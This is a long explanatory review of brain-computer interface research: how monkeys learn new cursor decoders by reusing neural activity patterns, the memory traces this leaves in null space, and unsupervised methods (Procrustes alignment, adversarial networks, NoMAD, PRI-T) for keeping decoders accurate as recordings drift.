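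There are 3,628,800 ways to shuffle ten numbers. For each one, the researchers used that day's activity to predict how the cursor would move, and they discarded the decoders that looked too easy or too hard. With 90 units there are more than 10^100 shuffles, so for monkey J they drew six million at random for each session and chose from those.

### What a monkey could learn in a day

Monkey J did 400 trials with the familiar decoder, 600 with the new one, and 200 with the familiar one again. Monkey L did 250, 400 and 200. The monkeys saw no cue on the screen that the decoder had changed or which kind of change it was.

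Performance had two parts, the success rate and the time taken to reach a target, so the researchers treated it as a point in a plane. Let d be the arrow from the monkey's performance just after the switch to its performance with the familiar decoder. Let l be the arrow from the same starting point to the best performance it reached in any block of 50 trials with the new decoder. The amount of learning is then

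L = (l · d) / (d · d).

A monkey scores 0 if it doesn't improve, 1 if it recovers fully, and 0.5 if it regains half of its lost successes and half of its lost speed.

The analysis covered 42 sessions with within-manifold changes, 28 from monkey J and 14 from monkey L, and 54 with outside-manifold changes, 39 from J and 15 from L. Both monkeys regained good control after within-manifold changes. After outside-manifold changes their performance mostly stayed poor, and the difference in learning was highly significant in each animal. Sadtler and colleagues excluded sessions in which the monkey attempted fewer than 100 trials with the new decoder. For monkey J, this removed nine outside-manifold sessions and two within-manifold sessions. If the monkey stopped because it could not manage the cursor, excluding these sessions makes the difference in learning look smaller than it was.

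After a within-manifold session, in which the monkeys had learned a new decoder over a few hundred trials, their performance with the familiar decoder dropped for a while, even though its weights had not changed. Performance did not drop after an outside-manifold session, in which they had largely failed to learn the new decoder. Successful practice with another decoder had thus temporarily made the familiar one, which had worked well earlier that day, worse at moving the cursor where the monkey wanted.

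The researchers checked whether outside-manifold decoders might be harder to learn for other reasons. Both kinds of change hurt performance equally at first and turned the decoder's two output dimensions by similar angles, roughly 40 to 80 degrees. Learning them would have required similar shifts in the units' preferred directions, and the monkeys' hands hardly moved under either. But monkey J's outside-manifold changes shuffled 39 units on average, so it had many more dimensions to search than the ten of a within-manifold change. For monkey L, the researchers therefore shuffled the units in ten blocks, which made the number of possible shuffles the same for both kinds of change. Monkey L still learned the within-manifold decoders better.

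These results cover learning within a day, so they don't contradict the earlier experiment, where mastering shuffled weights took days. The monkeys also didn't get better at learning new decoders over the course of the study, as they might have if they had struggled only because they weren't used to having their decoder switched.

### Old patterns put to new uses

Monkeys can learn a within-manifold decoder, but that result doesn't show how their neurons adapt. The ten dimensions allow many patterns that a monkey could produce but hasn't, and better patterns would move the cursor faster. The group added a third monkey, N, and compared neural activity in the last 50 trials with the familiar decoder to activity in the best 50 trials with the new one, across 48 within-manifold experiments. They had three hypotheses about what would change.

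Under realignment, the monkey finds the activity patterns that work best with the new decoder. Many of these would be new, because the patterns that moved the cursor well through the old decoder seldom move it strongly through the new one. Activity should therefore spread more widely along the new decoder's two dimensions.

Rescaling is a cruder way to compensate. Shuffling z gives some dimensions of activity more influence than before and others less. A monkey that rescales would vary its activity more along the dimensions that lost influence and less along those that gained it, much as a person turns a steering wheel further when it becomes less responsive.

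Under reassociation, the monkey only uses its existing neural activity patterns for different purposes. This limits its performance because those patterns suited the previous decoder.

For every experiment, the researchers computed the patterns each strategy would have produced within the manifold and within realistic limits on firing rates and noise. They then measured how far each pattern recorded after learning lay from its nearest neighbours among the patterns recorded before learning, and scaled the result by the spread of the earlier patterns. A value near zero means the overall set of patterns stayed the same. The recorded values were close to zero and statistically indistinguishable from those predicted for reassociation (p = 0.55). The values predicted for realignment and rescaling were both much larger.

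Two further comparisons also supported reassociation. The variance along a dimension did not depend on whether the new decoder had given that dimension more or less influence, which counts specifically against rescaling. The monkeys also took about as long to reach targets as reassociation predicted, and considerably longer than realignment predicted. None of them fully recovered its original speed. A fixed set of patterns explains this, because for some directions no old pattern moved the cursor quickly under the new decoder.

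Smaller amounts of realignment would be harder to rule out. The researchers calculated that if the patterns for each movement had shifted only 15% of the way towards their ideal positions, the monkeys would have performed as well as they did, and the overall set of patterns would have looked almost unchanged. But the patterns for each movement would also have stayed nearly where they were, and in the recordings they moved a good deal further. The monkeys might instead have kept, for each movement, only the old patterns that still worked. That would have narrowed the range of patterns for each movement, but the range didn't shrink, because each movement took over patterns previously used for other movements.

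The evidence for reassociation is strong but incomplete. In experiments where the monkey learned more, activity also spread slightly more along the new decoder's dimensions, so a little realignment may have been under way. The comparison also covers only the manifold's ten dimensions, so activity outside them could have changed undetected. The Simons Foundation's *Neural ‘Recycling’ Key to Short-Term Learning* (2018) compares the result to a driver adjusting to a car with touchier brakes by using familiar movements.

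### A swap that leaves no mark on the distribution

Reassociation can make a natural check on an old readout fail completely. The check compares the activity the readout receives today with the activity it received at calibration, and a small example shows how it can fail.

In a simplified example, a decoder uses the activity of two neural units, x1 and x2, to move a cursor left or right. The familiar decoder is y = x1 − x2, and positive values move the cursor right. The researchers then switch to y = x2 − x1. The monkey learns the new decoder by swapping two of its activity patterns, so that it now moves the cursor right with the pattern it used to use for left, and vice versa.

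| What the monkey wants | Pattern before | Familiar decoder's reading before | Pattern after | Familiar decoder's reading after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | (3, 1) | 2 | (1, 3) | −2 |
| Stay still | (2, 2) | 0 | (2, 2) | 0 |
| Move left | (1, 3) | −2 | (3, 1) | 2 |

Suppose the monkey wants each of these things 100 times before learning and 100 times after. Both recordings then contain 100 copies each of (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3). In both, each unit has a mean of 2 and a variance of 2/3, and the covariance between the units is −2/3. Every other statistic of the patterns is also the same, because the two collections are identical. Activity in the familiar decoder's null space is the same too, since x1 + x2 is always 4. The decoder's output also has the same distribution, with 2, 0 and −2 each appearing a third of the time. But an output of 2, which meant before learning that the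 monkey wanted to go right, means after learning that it wants to go left.

The swap is obvious to anyone who knows what the monkey was trying to do on a few trials, because the familiar decoder now outputs −2 on every trial with a target on the right. The researchers in these experiments always knew the monkey's goal, because they chose the targets.

The example works because the monkey aims left and right equally often. If it had aimed right on 150 trials and left on 50, the pattern (3, 1) would have appeared 150 times before learning and 50 times after, and comparing the recordings would have revealed a change. The comparison still would not have shown what had changed, because a monkey that kept its patterns and started aiming left more often would have produced the same second recording.

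In the real experiments, the patterns for different movements overlapped and shifted only partway, and no monkey swapped them cleanly. Still, the distance to earlier patterns, which is a check on the distribution of activity, stayed near zero while the monkeys changed which patterns they used for which movements. Performance dropped when the monkeys returned to the familiar decoder, which confirms that this change mattered to the old readout. Methods that repair a decoder by aligning today's distribution of activity with the old one would correct nothing in the two-unit example.

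### What remained after the familiar decoder returned

The drop in performance usually lasted no more than a few dozen trials. After that, the monkey steered well again with its familiar decoder, which indicated the monkey's aim as it had at the start of the day. This recovery alone does not show that the neurons had returned to their earlier activity.

Losey, Hennig and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Learning leaves a memory trace in motor cortex*, using recordings of all three monkeys from 43 sessions with within-manifold changes. Each session had three blocks of trials. The monkey used a familiar map (the paper's word for a decoder) for about 320 trials on average, then a new map for about 700, then the familiar map again for about 320. The researchers skipped the first 50 trials of the last block to give control time to settle. With eight targets in each session, they could make 344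 comparisons of activity for the same target and decoder before and after the monkey had learned the new map.

The researchers considered three possible outcomes. The neural activity might return to what it had been in the first block. It might differ for reasons unrelated to the new map, such as fatigue or arousal, which would be representational drift. Or it might differ in a way that suited the new map better, even though the monkey was no longer using that map. They called this last possibility a memory trace.

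To test whether the activity had reverted, they measured the distance between the average patterns of the two familiar blocks in the ten-dimensional space. As a control, they shuffled the labels marking which block each moment came from. The real distances were clearly larger than the shuffled ones, so the activity had not simply returned to its earlier pattern.

Telling drift from a memory trace required a way of scoring activity against a map that was not connected to the cursor. The researchers used a quantity they call progress,

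p_t = e_t · (B z_t),

where e_t is an arrow of length 1 from the cursor to the target and B z_t is the push that the activity at that moment gives the cursor through a particular map. Progress is the part of the push that points towards the target, in millimetres per second. It leaves out the velocity carried over from the previous moment, so it is smaller than the cursor's full speed. Anyone who has the activity can calculate it for either map by choosing the corresponding B. The memory trace is

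progress through the new map in the second familiar block − progress through the new map in the first.

Suppose again that there are two units, with the familiar map y = x1 + x2 and the new map w = 2x1, and that the monkey needs a speed of 4. In the first block it produces (1, 3), which gives 4 through the familiar map and would give 2 through the new one. It then learns to use the new map. When the familiar map returns, the monkey produces (2, 2), which would give 4 through either map. The memory trace is the increase in the new map's output, 4 − 2 = 2. The activity has changed by (1, −1), for which the familiar map gives 0, so the whole change lies in the familiar map's null space.

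The monkeys' activity changed in a similar way, though less consistently. The trace was positive for 218 of the 344 targets (63%), and positive on average both across targets and across sessions. It was 14.5 millimetres per second for one target that the researchers use as an illustration. They do not give an overall average, but most of the session averages they plot lie between −10 and 20 millimetres per second. In monkey J, 62% of trials in the second familiar block showed more progress through the new map than the first block's average for the same target. The share was 66% in monkey N and 54% in monkey L, which learned the new maps less well. Monkey L's data alone showed no reliable trace when the researchers compared targets.

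The effect is modest but consistent in two animals. A general shift in the recordings is unlikely to have produced it. Because the maps are linear, a shift that pushed the cursor towards one target through the new map would push it away from the opposite target, and the two would roughly cancel in a session's average. In the 22 sessions long enough to check, the trace was still there after more than 200 trials back with the familiar map.

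Losey and colleagues also report that targets with more learning had larger traces, with R² values of 0.25, 0.29 and 0.13 in monkeys J, N and L. These correlations are weaker evidence of a link than they appear, because both quantities are calculated by subtracting progress in the first familiar block from a measure of progress through the new map. If progress in that first block happens to be low for some target, the target will seem to show both more learning and a larger trace. Even if the three progress values were unrelated and had equal spread, the shared subtraction would produce an R² of 0.25. The lack of a reliable trace in the monkey that learned least is better support for a link, though it rests on one animal.

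### Where the familiar readout could not see

To find out how the trace could coexist with good control, the researchers split the activity in two. If the columns of R are perpendicular unit directions spanning the two dimensions that move the cursor, and the columns of N do the same for the eight in the familiar map's null space, then

z = R Rᵀ z + N Nᵀ z.

They calculated a separate memory trace from each part for the 218 targets whose total trace was positive. The trace from the null space was reliably positive, but the trace from the dimensions that move the cursor was not significantly different from zero (p = 0.17). Selecting targets with a positive total should tend to make both traces look positive, so the lack of a clear effect in the cursor dimensions is more convincing. The researchers conclude that the memory trace lay mostly in the null space. They give no overall percentage,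 and for individual targets either part could be positive or negative.

Control was slightly worse in the second familiar block. The monkeys were slower for 296 of the 344 targets, by about a quarter of a second on average, which Losey and colleagues attribute to tiredness and reduced thirst. The trace was larger for the other 48 targets, which the monkeys reached faster than before. This is evidence against the trace being a compromise between the two maps, because a compromise should have been largest where control was worst.

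When the familiar map returned, the monkey did the old task in a new way instead of just undoing part of what it had learned. Undoing it would have moved the average activity pattern straight back along the path it took during learning, at an angle of 180 degrees to it, but the actual angles were mostly well short of that.

In the same three monkeys, Hennig and colleagues found a pairing between activity that moves the cursor and activity in the null space. The memory trace suggests that this pairing can change within a day. After learning, similar cursor movements came with different null-space activity, and part of the difference reflected what the monkey had just learned.

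Someone watching the cursor or reading the familiar decoder's output could not have noticed this. Average activity patterns did differ between blocks, but drift would also have produced a difference. The researchers could interpret the change only by running the new map offline on activity that was controlling the cursor through the familiar decoder. In the final block, the new map worked much like a held-out readout because it affected neither the cursor nor the monkey's reward, though it wasn't strictly held out, since the monkey had trained with it an hour earlier. The researchers also knew which readout to test because they had chosen the new map themselves. Without that knowledge, they would have had many directions to test in the eight null dimensions and little reason to prefer one.

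### Learning by changing the input to motor cortex

A monkey can learn to reuse its existing patterns within an hour, but not make new ones that quickly. One explanation, called re-aiming, is that fast learning leaves the wiring of motor cortex alone and changes only the commands that reach it from elsewhere. For example, if the pattern that normally goes with reaching left now moves the cursor up, the monkey learns to issue the command for reaching left whenever it wants the cursor to go up.

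The idea is attractive because it makes the learning problem small. Motor cortex contains trillions of synapses, and the monkey can't see the decoder's weights, so it would have to work out by trial and error which synapses to adjust. Commands for movement vary in far fewer ways, and two numbers might be enough to describe the command for a reach across a flat surface.

Theorists built a model to see how much re-aiming could explain. A simulated motor cortex, with random connections, receives input u that depends on a short list of command variables θ. Its activity passes through a decoder to give an output y. The connections stay fixed, and learning consists of finding the θ that minimises

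‖y(θ) − y*‖² + γ‖u(θ)‖²,

where y* is the output that the task requires. The second term is a cost that keeps the input from growing without limit.

The theorists then repeated the Sadtler experiment on the model, with 100 decoders of each kind and two command variables available for learning. Adjusting the commands could usually bring the output close to its targets for within-manifold decoders, but not for most outside-manifold decoders. With only two command variables, the activity the model could produce lay almost entirely inside the manifold, so no commands could produce the patterns those decoders needed.

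The theorists also tested one of the model's predictions on recordings from the three monkeys. Firing rates can rise a long way but can't fall below zero, so the activity patterns a monkey can produce extend further in one direction than in others. After learning, the monkey should therefore push the cursor harder towards some targets than others, and the theorists could calculate which ones from activity recorded before the switch. Across 46 sessions, the monkeys' best progress towards a target tended to be lower the further the target's direction was from the predicted best direction, with a correlation of −0.41, compared with −0.66 in the model. This supports re-aiming but doesn't distinguish it from other strategies that reuse old patterns, because they would have the same limits.

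In some experiments, researchers rotate the direction in which a random subset of neurons pushes the cursor and leave the others alone. After learning, all the neurons tend to shift their preferred directions, but the rotated ones shift more. This larger shift does not prove that the brain adjusted those neurons individually, because the re-aiming model shows a similar difference with its connections fixed, when it has enough command variables to adjust.

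The theory doesn't explain how a monkey finds the right commands, and the experiments didn't measure the commands in the model. Recordings from areas that help plan movements can come closer to measuring them. *Frontal and parietal planning signals encode adapted motor commands* describes an experiment in which monkeys controlled a cursor whose direction of movement the researchers had rotated, while electrodes recorded from premotor and parietal cortex. The main finding was that planning activity in these areas reflects the adapted command. Re-aiming would predict this, since the adjustment is already present before the movement begins.

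Re-aiming also changes how the two-unit example of a swap can be interpreted. Suppose the pattern (3, 1) normally goes with the command to reach right. After the swap, a monkey that wants the cursor to go left issues the command to reach right and produces (3, 1). The familiar decoder reads 2, which is wrong as a measure of the monkey's goal for the cursor but still correct as a measure of the command reaching motor cortex, because the change occurred upstream, between the goal and the command. Researchers can use the targets on the screen to detect the error about the goal, but they would need an independent record of the command to check whether the reading still matches it.

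### New patterns after days of practice

Reassociation describes learning over one or two hours. *New neural activity patterns emerge with long-term learning* (2019), from the same group, found that with longer practice monkeys can produce patterns they did not produce before, and that those patterns cause the improvement in behaviour. This causal claim is easier to defend than those in most studies of learning, because the researchers had built the only link between the neurons and the cursor and knew exactly how each pattern would move it. The University of Pittsburgh's *Pitt and CMU Researchers Discover How the Brain Changes* describes the work as explaining how a novice becomes an expert.

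The monkeys did this with outside-manifold decoders, the kind they had failed to learn within a single session. They needed several days, thousands of trials, and training that raised the difficulty in steps. So the limit that Sadtler and colleagues found applies to what neurons can readily do in one session, and isn't a permanent limit on what the population can produce.

Re-aiming might also explain this. When the theorists let their model adjust about 15 to 20 command variables instead of two, it handled outside-manifold decoders about as well as it had handled the others. Searching that many variables by trial and error would be slow, which fits the days of practice. Alternatively, the connections within motor cortex may change. The present evidence doesn't settle which happens, and both could contribute.

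*Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* describes a simulated network that recovers from outside-manifold changes by adjusting its decoder while tracking the space that its activity occupies. Freezing the estimate of that space reduced performance, even though the decoder's weights could still adapt. Nobody has yet run the matching experiment in an animal, but the familiar decoder in the Pittsburgh experiments also relied on both weights and an estimate of the space, and long practice could in principle make either one out of date.

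New patterns are easier to notice than old patterns with new uses. If units 1 and 2 have always fired equally and one day produce the pattern (4, 1, 2), a comparison with the calibration data will show the change, even if we don't know what the monkey was trying to do. The fastest learning in these experiments left no such sign. An old readout may therefore be hardest to check in the first hours after a system starts to adapt, when its users are least likely to suspect it.

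## Realigning changed activity to an old decoder

An old decoder can stop working even if the user has learned nothing, because the electrodes no longer record the same neurons. *Stabilizing brain-computer interfaces through alignment of latent dynamics* (Karpowicz, Ali and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual causes: electrodes shift in the tissue or malfunction, cells die, and the body reacts to the implant. The brain may still produce the same activity for the same movement, but the decoder receives a different sample of it.

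Recalibrating a decoder with labelled data interrupts normal use of the device, because the user has to follow cues while activity is recorded. Researchers have therefore looked for repairs that need no cues. Most of these repairs keep the old decoder's weights and transform today's activity to resemble the activity the decoder was fitted to. A method called PRI-T instead estimates where the user was trying to go and refits the weights.

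### How quickly a decoder goes out of date

*Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces* (Wilson, Stein and colleagues, 2025) measured the decay in 73 sessions over five years with one participant, T5, a man with a spinal cord injury and 192 electrodes in his motor cortex. It distinguishes two kinds of change. In a baseline shift, an electrode's average firing rate rises or falls, but the electrode still responds to the same directions of movement. In a tuning change, the electrode starts responding to a different direction or responds less strongly.

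Baseline shifts add a constant error to the decoder's output, which can ruin control but is easy to remove by subtracting the new averages. One or two weeks after calibration, this error was typically 79% as large as the output from T5's strongest push towards a target. In one example, removing it raised R² from −0.21 to 0.23, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

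Subtracting averages does not correct for changes in tuning. In another example, an old decoder with updated averages had an R² of −0.016, while a new decoder reached 0.53 on the same day. To follow tuning over time, the researchers fitted a decoder to each session and measured the angle between the decoders' weights. Noise alone produced a median angle of 41° within a single session. After one or two weeks, the angle was 71° and the median R² had fallen from 0.39 to 0.21.

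We can't tell from these measurements why the tuning changed. Wilson and colleagues list changes in the user's behaviour among the possible causes, along with moving electrodes and ageing devices. Recording faults are easier to isolate when animals make well-practised movements with their own hands. Ma, Rizzoglio and colleagues recorded six monkeys that had already learned their tasks in *Using adversarial networks to extend brain computer interface decoding accuracy over time* (2023). The monkeys' movements stayed largely the same over one to three months, but the recorded neurons changed, and decoders could lose much of their accuracy within days. The monkeys weren't using the decoder to control anything, so they couldn't learn from its errors.

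After a recording fault, the old relation between the brain's activity and the movement still exists, so a repair only has to recover it from the new recordings. This can't be done after reassociation, in which old activity patterns become associated with new intentions, because the old relation no longer exists.

### Four targets, one cloud

If the user makes the same movements as before, some transformation of today's activity patterns should give them the same distribution as the patterns at calibration. Alignment methods look for such a transformation. Several may match the distributions equally well, but only one of them restores the old meaning of the decoder's output.

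For example, a user might aim at four targets equally often. After preprocessing, each pattern of neural activity is a pair of numbers, and the decoder reads the first as rightward velocity and the second as upward velocity. Weeks later, the electrodes are recording different neurons, and every pattern has rotated by 90 degrees.

| Intended movement | Pattern at calibration | Pattern some weeks later | Where the old decoder now sends the cursor |
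|---|---|---|---|
| Right | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | Up |
| Up | (0, 2) | (−2, 0) | Left |
| Left | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) | Down |
| Down | (0, −2) | (2, 0) | Right |

Without labels, the two sets of patterns are the same four points, so both have a mean of (0, 0), a variance of 2 in each coordinate and no covariance. As in the earlier left–right swap, a method that only compares distributions would find nothing to correct. The distributions would match equally well if the points were left unchanged, rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, or reflected in any of four ways, but only one of these eight transformations is right.

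A user's tendency to aim in some directions more than others would help the alignment only if it stayed the same. If the user mostly aimed right during calibration but now mostly aims up, the method will match activity for "up" to activity for "right", and the measured fit will still be excellent.

The problem also arises outside toy examples. Karpowicz and colleagues point out that an earlier method, which searched through candidate rotations, fails when the movements are symmetric. Wilson and colleagues note that neurons tuned to velocity can produce a cloud that looks the same from every angle, so choosing the right rotation requires information besides the cloud.

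### Electrodes that have not changed

Degenhart, Bishop and colleagues (2020), in *Stabilization of a brain-computer interface via the alignment of low-dimensional spaces*, used the electrodes themselves. Their stabiliser starts with factor analysis, which describes the firing rates x as

x = Lz + m + noise,

where z is a short list of shared signals and m holds the average rates. L has one row per electrode, and the row gives the electrode's loadings, which are how strongly it follows each shared signal. The decoder reads z.

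On a later day the stabiliser fits a new factor analysis, with loadings L′ and signals z′. Its axes are arbitrary, because turning the loadings one way and the signals the other leaves the predicted firing rates as they were. The stabiliser therefore needs to find the turn that brings the new axes back to the old ones. It discards the electrodes whose loadings have changed most, keeps a set S, and solves what mathematicians call a Procrustes problem:

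minimise ‖L_S − L′_S O‖² subject to OᵀO = I.

The constraint allows O to rotate or reflect the axes but not to stretch them. The old decoder then receives Oᵀz′.

In the four-target example, suppose electrode A has loadings (1, 0) at calibration and electrode B has (0, 1). Some weeks later, the new analysis gives (0, 1) for A and (−1, 0) for B. The squared mismatch between the old and new loadings is 4 with no rotation, 4 after a half turn, and 8 after a quarter turn anticlockwise. A quarter turn clockwise reduces it to 0 and also returns the new pattern for "right", (0, 2), to (2, 0). With electrode A alone, a mirror image that confuses up with down would have fitted just as well.

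Degenhart and colleagues tested the stabiliser online, while two rhesus monkeys used it to control a cursor. It restored proficient control after severe and abrupt changes in the recordings, and it could outperform recalibration with labels. Byron Yu writes in the study's *Reporting Summary* that each session compared control with and without the stabiliser, and that the monkeys had no sign of when it was switched. According to Wilson and colleagues, the tests covered five days.

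Wilson and colleagues later tried the stabiliser on 239 pairs of T5's sessions, all close enough together that updating the averages alone gave a usable decoder. Updating the averages gave a median of 78% of the score of a decoder refitted with labels. The stabiliser raised this to about 90%. It did much worse on pairs with larger changes, possibly because too few unchanged electrodes remained to determine the rotation.

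Even with plenty of anchors, the stabiliser does not fully recover the decoder's meaning. An electrode's loadings describe how its activity varies with that of the other electrodes, not what the user intends, so the stabiliser too could leave a left–right swap uncorrected.

### Training one network to fool another

The adversarial methods that Ma and colleagues compared do not require the transformation to be a rotation. One network, the generator, transforms today's firing rates, and a second, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the result from recordings made at calibration. Training adjusts the generator until the discriminator can no longer distinguish the two. The old decoder then receives the transformed activity.

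In the older version, ADAN, the discriminator compresses each pattern to ten numbers, rebuilds it, and compares the distributions of the rebuilding errors. Cycle-GAN works directly on the full list of firing rates. It also trains a generator G2 that goes from the calibration day to today, and penalises the pair if going there and back doesn't return the original pattern:

G2(G1(x)) ≈ x and G1(G2(x₀)) ≈ x₀,

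where x is a pattern from today and x₀ is one from calibration. The penalty rules out transformations that merge different patterns into one.

It does not settle the four-target problem. If G1 applies a wrong quarter turn and G2 applies the opposite one, the distributions still match and every pattern still returns to where it started. Neither method uses the order in which patterns occur, so that order can't help correct the error either.

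Nevertheless, both methods worked on real recordings, including tasks with eight evenly spaced targets. Ma and colleagues tested them offline on activity recorded while monkeys used their hands. The seven datasets each covered roughly 30 to 100 days. The old decoders consistently failed on later days without alignment. Alignment brought their accuracy one day after calibration close to that of a decoder refitted that day, which had an R² of a little over 0.7. Cycle-GAN fell short by 0.02, ADAN by 0.06 and a Procrustes method based on the stabiliser by 0.11. The shortfalls grew with time. On one monkey's uninterrupted recordings, which included the pauses between trials, they were 0.05, 0.14 and 0.18.

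The comparison was slightly unfair to the idea behind the stabiliser, because Ma and colleagues fitted the rotation to all the electrodes instead of selecting stable ones. They did so after finding that including more electrodes did not reduce accuracy.

The most likely reason a wrong quarter turn did not spoil the results is that real clouds of activity are lopsided. Firing rates can't fall below zero, and each electrode has its own range, so a turned cloud of 96 firing rates generally won't coincide with the original. But the procedure also used labels, even though the training was unsupervised. Ma and colleagues trained each adversarial network for 400 passes through the data and reported the version with the best decoder accuracy on held-out trials. Computing that accuracy requires knowing the true movements, so somebody using the method at home would need another way to choose a version.

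Ma and colleagues also looked at what the transformation did to the signals from individual electrodes. By day 95, one electrode no longer picked up its neuron. Both methods generated activity for it that matched day 0 for every direction of force, presumably by inferring it from the remaining electrodes. This helps the decoder, which uses a signal from that electrode, but it would mislead anyone who took the aligned signal for a recording of that neuron. On a standard measure of the distance between distributions, Cycle-GAN reduced the difference between days from 1.42 to 0.09, close to the 0.06 found within a single day. In the four-target example, an alignment that was wrong by a quarter turn would score equally well on this measure.

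### Using the order of events

Each pattern of brain activity tends to lead to particular others. These regularities, called dynamics, are further evidence about which pattern is which. NoMAD, a method developed by Karpowicz and colleagues, uses these dynamics.

At calibration, the researchers train a recurrent neural network to reproduce the recorded spikes step by step from an internal state, and fit a decoder to that state. On a later day, they freeze the part of the network that carries the dynamics. They then train a small network in front of it, along with the layers that connect the model to the electrodes, so that the distribution of internal states matches the one at calibration and the predicted firing rates fit that day's spikes. This training uses no information about the movements.

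The first aim is weaker than matching the whole cloud, because NoMAD compares only the means and covariances of the states. In the four-target example, these would be the same after a rotation by any angle. The second aim can identify the correct rotation by using the dynamics. Suppose that at calibration activity reached (2, 0) in one step but took two steps to reach each of the other three points. Some weeks later, the one-step path leads to (0, 2). Since the frozen network produces a one-step path only to (2, 0), it can reproduce the new spikes well only if the alignment rotates (0, 2) back to (2, 0). If all four paths were identical except for their angles, the dynamics would fit every quarter turn equally well and could not identify the correct one.

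Karpowicz and colleagues tested NoMAD offline on recordings from two monkeys. One pressed with its wrist in 20 sessions over 95 days, and the other reached with its arm in 12 sessions over 38 days. For every ordered pair of sessions, they calibrated on one and tested on the other.

| Method | Wrist: median R², same day | Wrist: median R², other days | Reaching: median R², same day | Reaching: median R², other days |
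|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old decoder, no alignment | 0.84 | 0.14 within 5 days, then below 0 | 0.83 | 0.02 within 5 days, then mostly below 0 |
| Factor analysis and Procrustes | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| ADAN | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| NoMAD | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.78 |

NoMAD never produced an R² below 0. Ma and colleagues object that part of its lead comes not from alignment but from its recurrent network smoothing the recordings, which put NoMAD ahead even on the day of calibration. They are right, but smoothing doesn't explain the whole lead. On the wrist task, NoMAD's R² fell by about 0.06 from the calibration day to other days, while ADAN's fell by about 0.27. ADAN might have done better with different training settings, since Ma and colleagues found it very sensitive to them, and Karpowicz and colleagues used the same ones for both monkeys.

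It is also unclear how much the dynamics contributed to selecting the right rotation. In one example, 95 days after calibration, the decoder had an R² of 0.59 before alignment training began, 0.80 after one pass through the data, and 0.88 at the end. If training starts nearer to the right rotation than to any wrong one, it may settle on the right one just because it is nearest. A larger change in the recordings would be a harder test.

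The researchers analysed recordings from T11, a paralysed man who had been controlling a cursor with another decoder. Nobody in the study controlled a cursor through NoMAD. The researchers combined NoMAD with retrospective target inference (RTI), an existing method that waits until the user selects something, assumes he was heading there, and refits the decoder on the preceding few seconds. In two sessions the old decoder alone had a median R² of 0.32 and 0.49. RTI raised these to 0.46 and 0.67, NoMAD to 0.66 and 0.79, and the combination to 0.72 and 0.83. The methods were correcting for changes across gaps within a session, so these results are little evidence of how well they handle drift over weeks.

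### Inferring targets from the cursor's path

PRI-T, which Wilson and colleagues developed from RTI, infers which targets would best explain the cursor's movements, even when those movements are clumsy. It doesn't compare distributions of neural activity.

The method divides the screen into a 20 by 20 grid and treats the square containing the target as unknown. It assumes that every 20 milliseconds the target stays put with probability 0.999 and otherwise moves to one of the other 399 squares, each equally likely. Under this prior, a target lasts about 20 seconds on average. T5's trials lasted closer to one second, so the cursor's path has to provide strong evidence that the target has changed.

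The evidence is the angle θ between the cursor's direction of travel and the direction from the cursor to a possible target. The probability of each angle is proportional to

exp(κ cos θ),

which is highest when the cursor heads straight for the target. The number κ sets how sharply the probability falls off. Say κ is 2 and the cursor is moving 10 degrees above horizontal. A target directly to the right then explains the movement about 5 times as well as one directly above. Three such steps in a row favour the right-hand target by about 130 to 1. PRI-T lowers κ when the cursor is close to the possible target, because there a small change in position can change the angle a great deal.

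Standard algorithms then find the most probable sequence of targets, Ĥ_t, and the probability of the likeliest target at each moment. PRI-T squares that probability to get a weight w_t and refits the decoder D by minimising

Σ w_t ‖(Ĥ_t − p_t) − D x_t‖²,

where p_t is the cursor's position and x_t the neural activity. This is ordinary calibration with guessed targets. It shares the assumption that Card and colleagues made with known ones, that the user always means to move straight to the target.

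In the four-target example, a user who wants to go right sees the cursor go up. If PRI-T had only that first movement, it would infer a target at the top of the screen and confirm the decoder's mistake. But the user can see the error. As the cursor drifts away, the direction to the target changes, and so does the movement he attempts. Suppose he always aims straight at the target with a speed proportional to the distance, and the decoder turns every command by an angle φ. The distance r then follows

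r(t) = r(0) exp(−ct cos φ),

where c sets the speed. At 60 degrees the cursor spirals in at half the normal rate, and the place where it ends up reveals the target. At exactly 90 degrees it circles the target for ever, and beyond that it moves away. The structure of the task can break the tie only while the user still has some control.

Offline, the user can't correct for the errors of the decoder being tested, because a different decoder drove the cursor they were watching. On the 239 pairs of T5's sessions, PRI-T, ADAN and the stabiliser each reached about 90% of the score of a decoder refitted with labelled data. Averaging the outputs of PRI-T and the stabiliser gave 96%, which suggests that their errors partly differ. Every method failed once the angle between the old and new decoder weights passed roughly 90 degrees.

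### Many small repairs

If no method can correct for large changes, engineers can repair the decoder every day, while the changes are small. Wilson and colleagues first tried this on a simulated user whose tuning drifted at the rate they had measured in T5. After 60 days, trials took 9.6 seconds with an unrepaired decoder, close to the 10-second limit, and 1.5 seconds with a decoder refitted each day using known targets. With PRI-T, trials took 7.9 seconds if it corrected for all 60 days in one step, but 1.5 seconds if it ran daily. With daily RTI, they took 1.8 seconds.

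Daily repairs worked less well for the stabiliser. Its trials took twice as long as those of the labelled decoder, and in some sessions the simulated user had no control at all. Each day's rotation contains a small error, and the errors add up. With independent errors of 3 degrees a day, for example, the typical total after 60 days would be 3 × √60, or about 23 degrees. More data each day can make new errors smaller but can't remove old ones. Wilson and colleagues confirmed this by starting the simulation with a decoder at least 70 degrees out of line. The stabiliser never reduced the error, while PRI-T and RTI greatly reduced it because they compare the decoder with the screen each day.

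Karpowicz and colleagues also found that the Procrustes method performed worse when run from one session to the next, so they aligned every session directly to the first. That made sense for their monkeys, whose recordings NoMAD could still align after 95 days. T5's tuning may have changed too fast for aligning directly to the first session. The simulation also somewhat favoured daily repair, because the researchers made the drift unusually even from day to day, as they expect it to be in future implants with many more electrodes.

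In the 28-day online test, T5 moved a cursor to random targets, alternating between three decoders: one that PRI-T kept refitting, one used with the stabiliser, and a fixed one with updated averages. He was consistently fastest with PRI-T, which never received the true targets after day 0. The stabiliser was erratic and often no better than the fixed decoder. In the second week the researchers also recorded attempted movements without cursor feedback. The correlation between decoder output and intended direction was 0.14 higher with PRI-T than with the stabiliser, an improvement of 81%.

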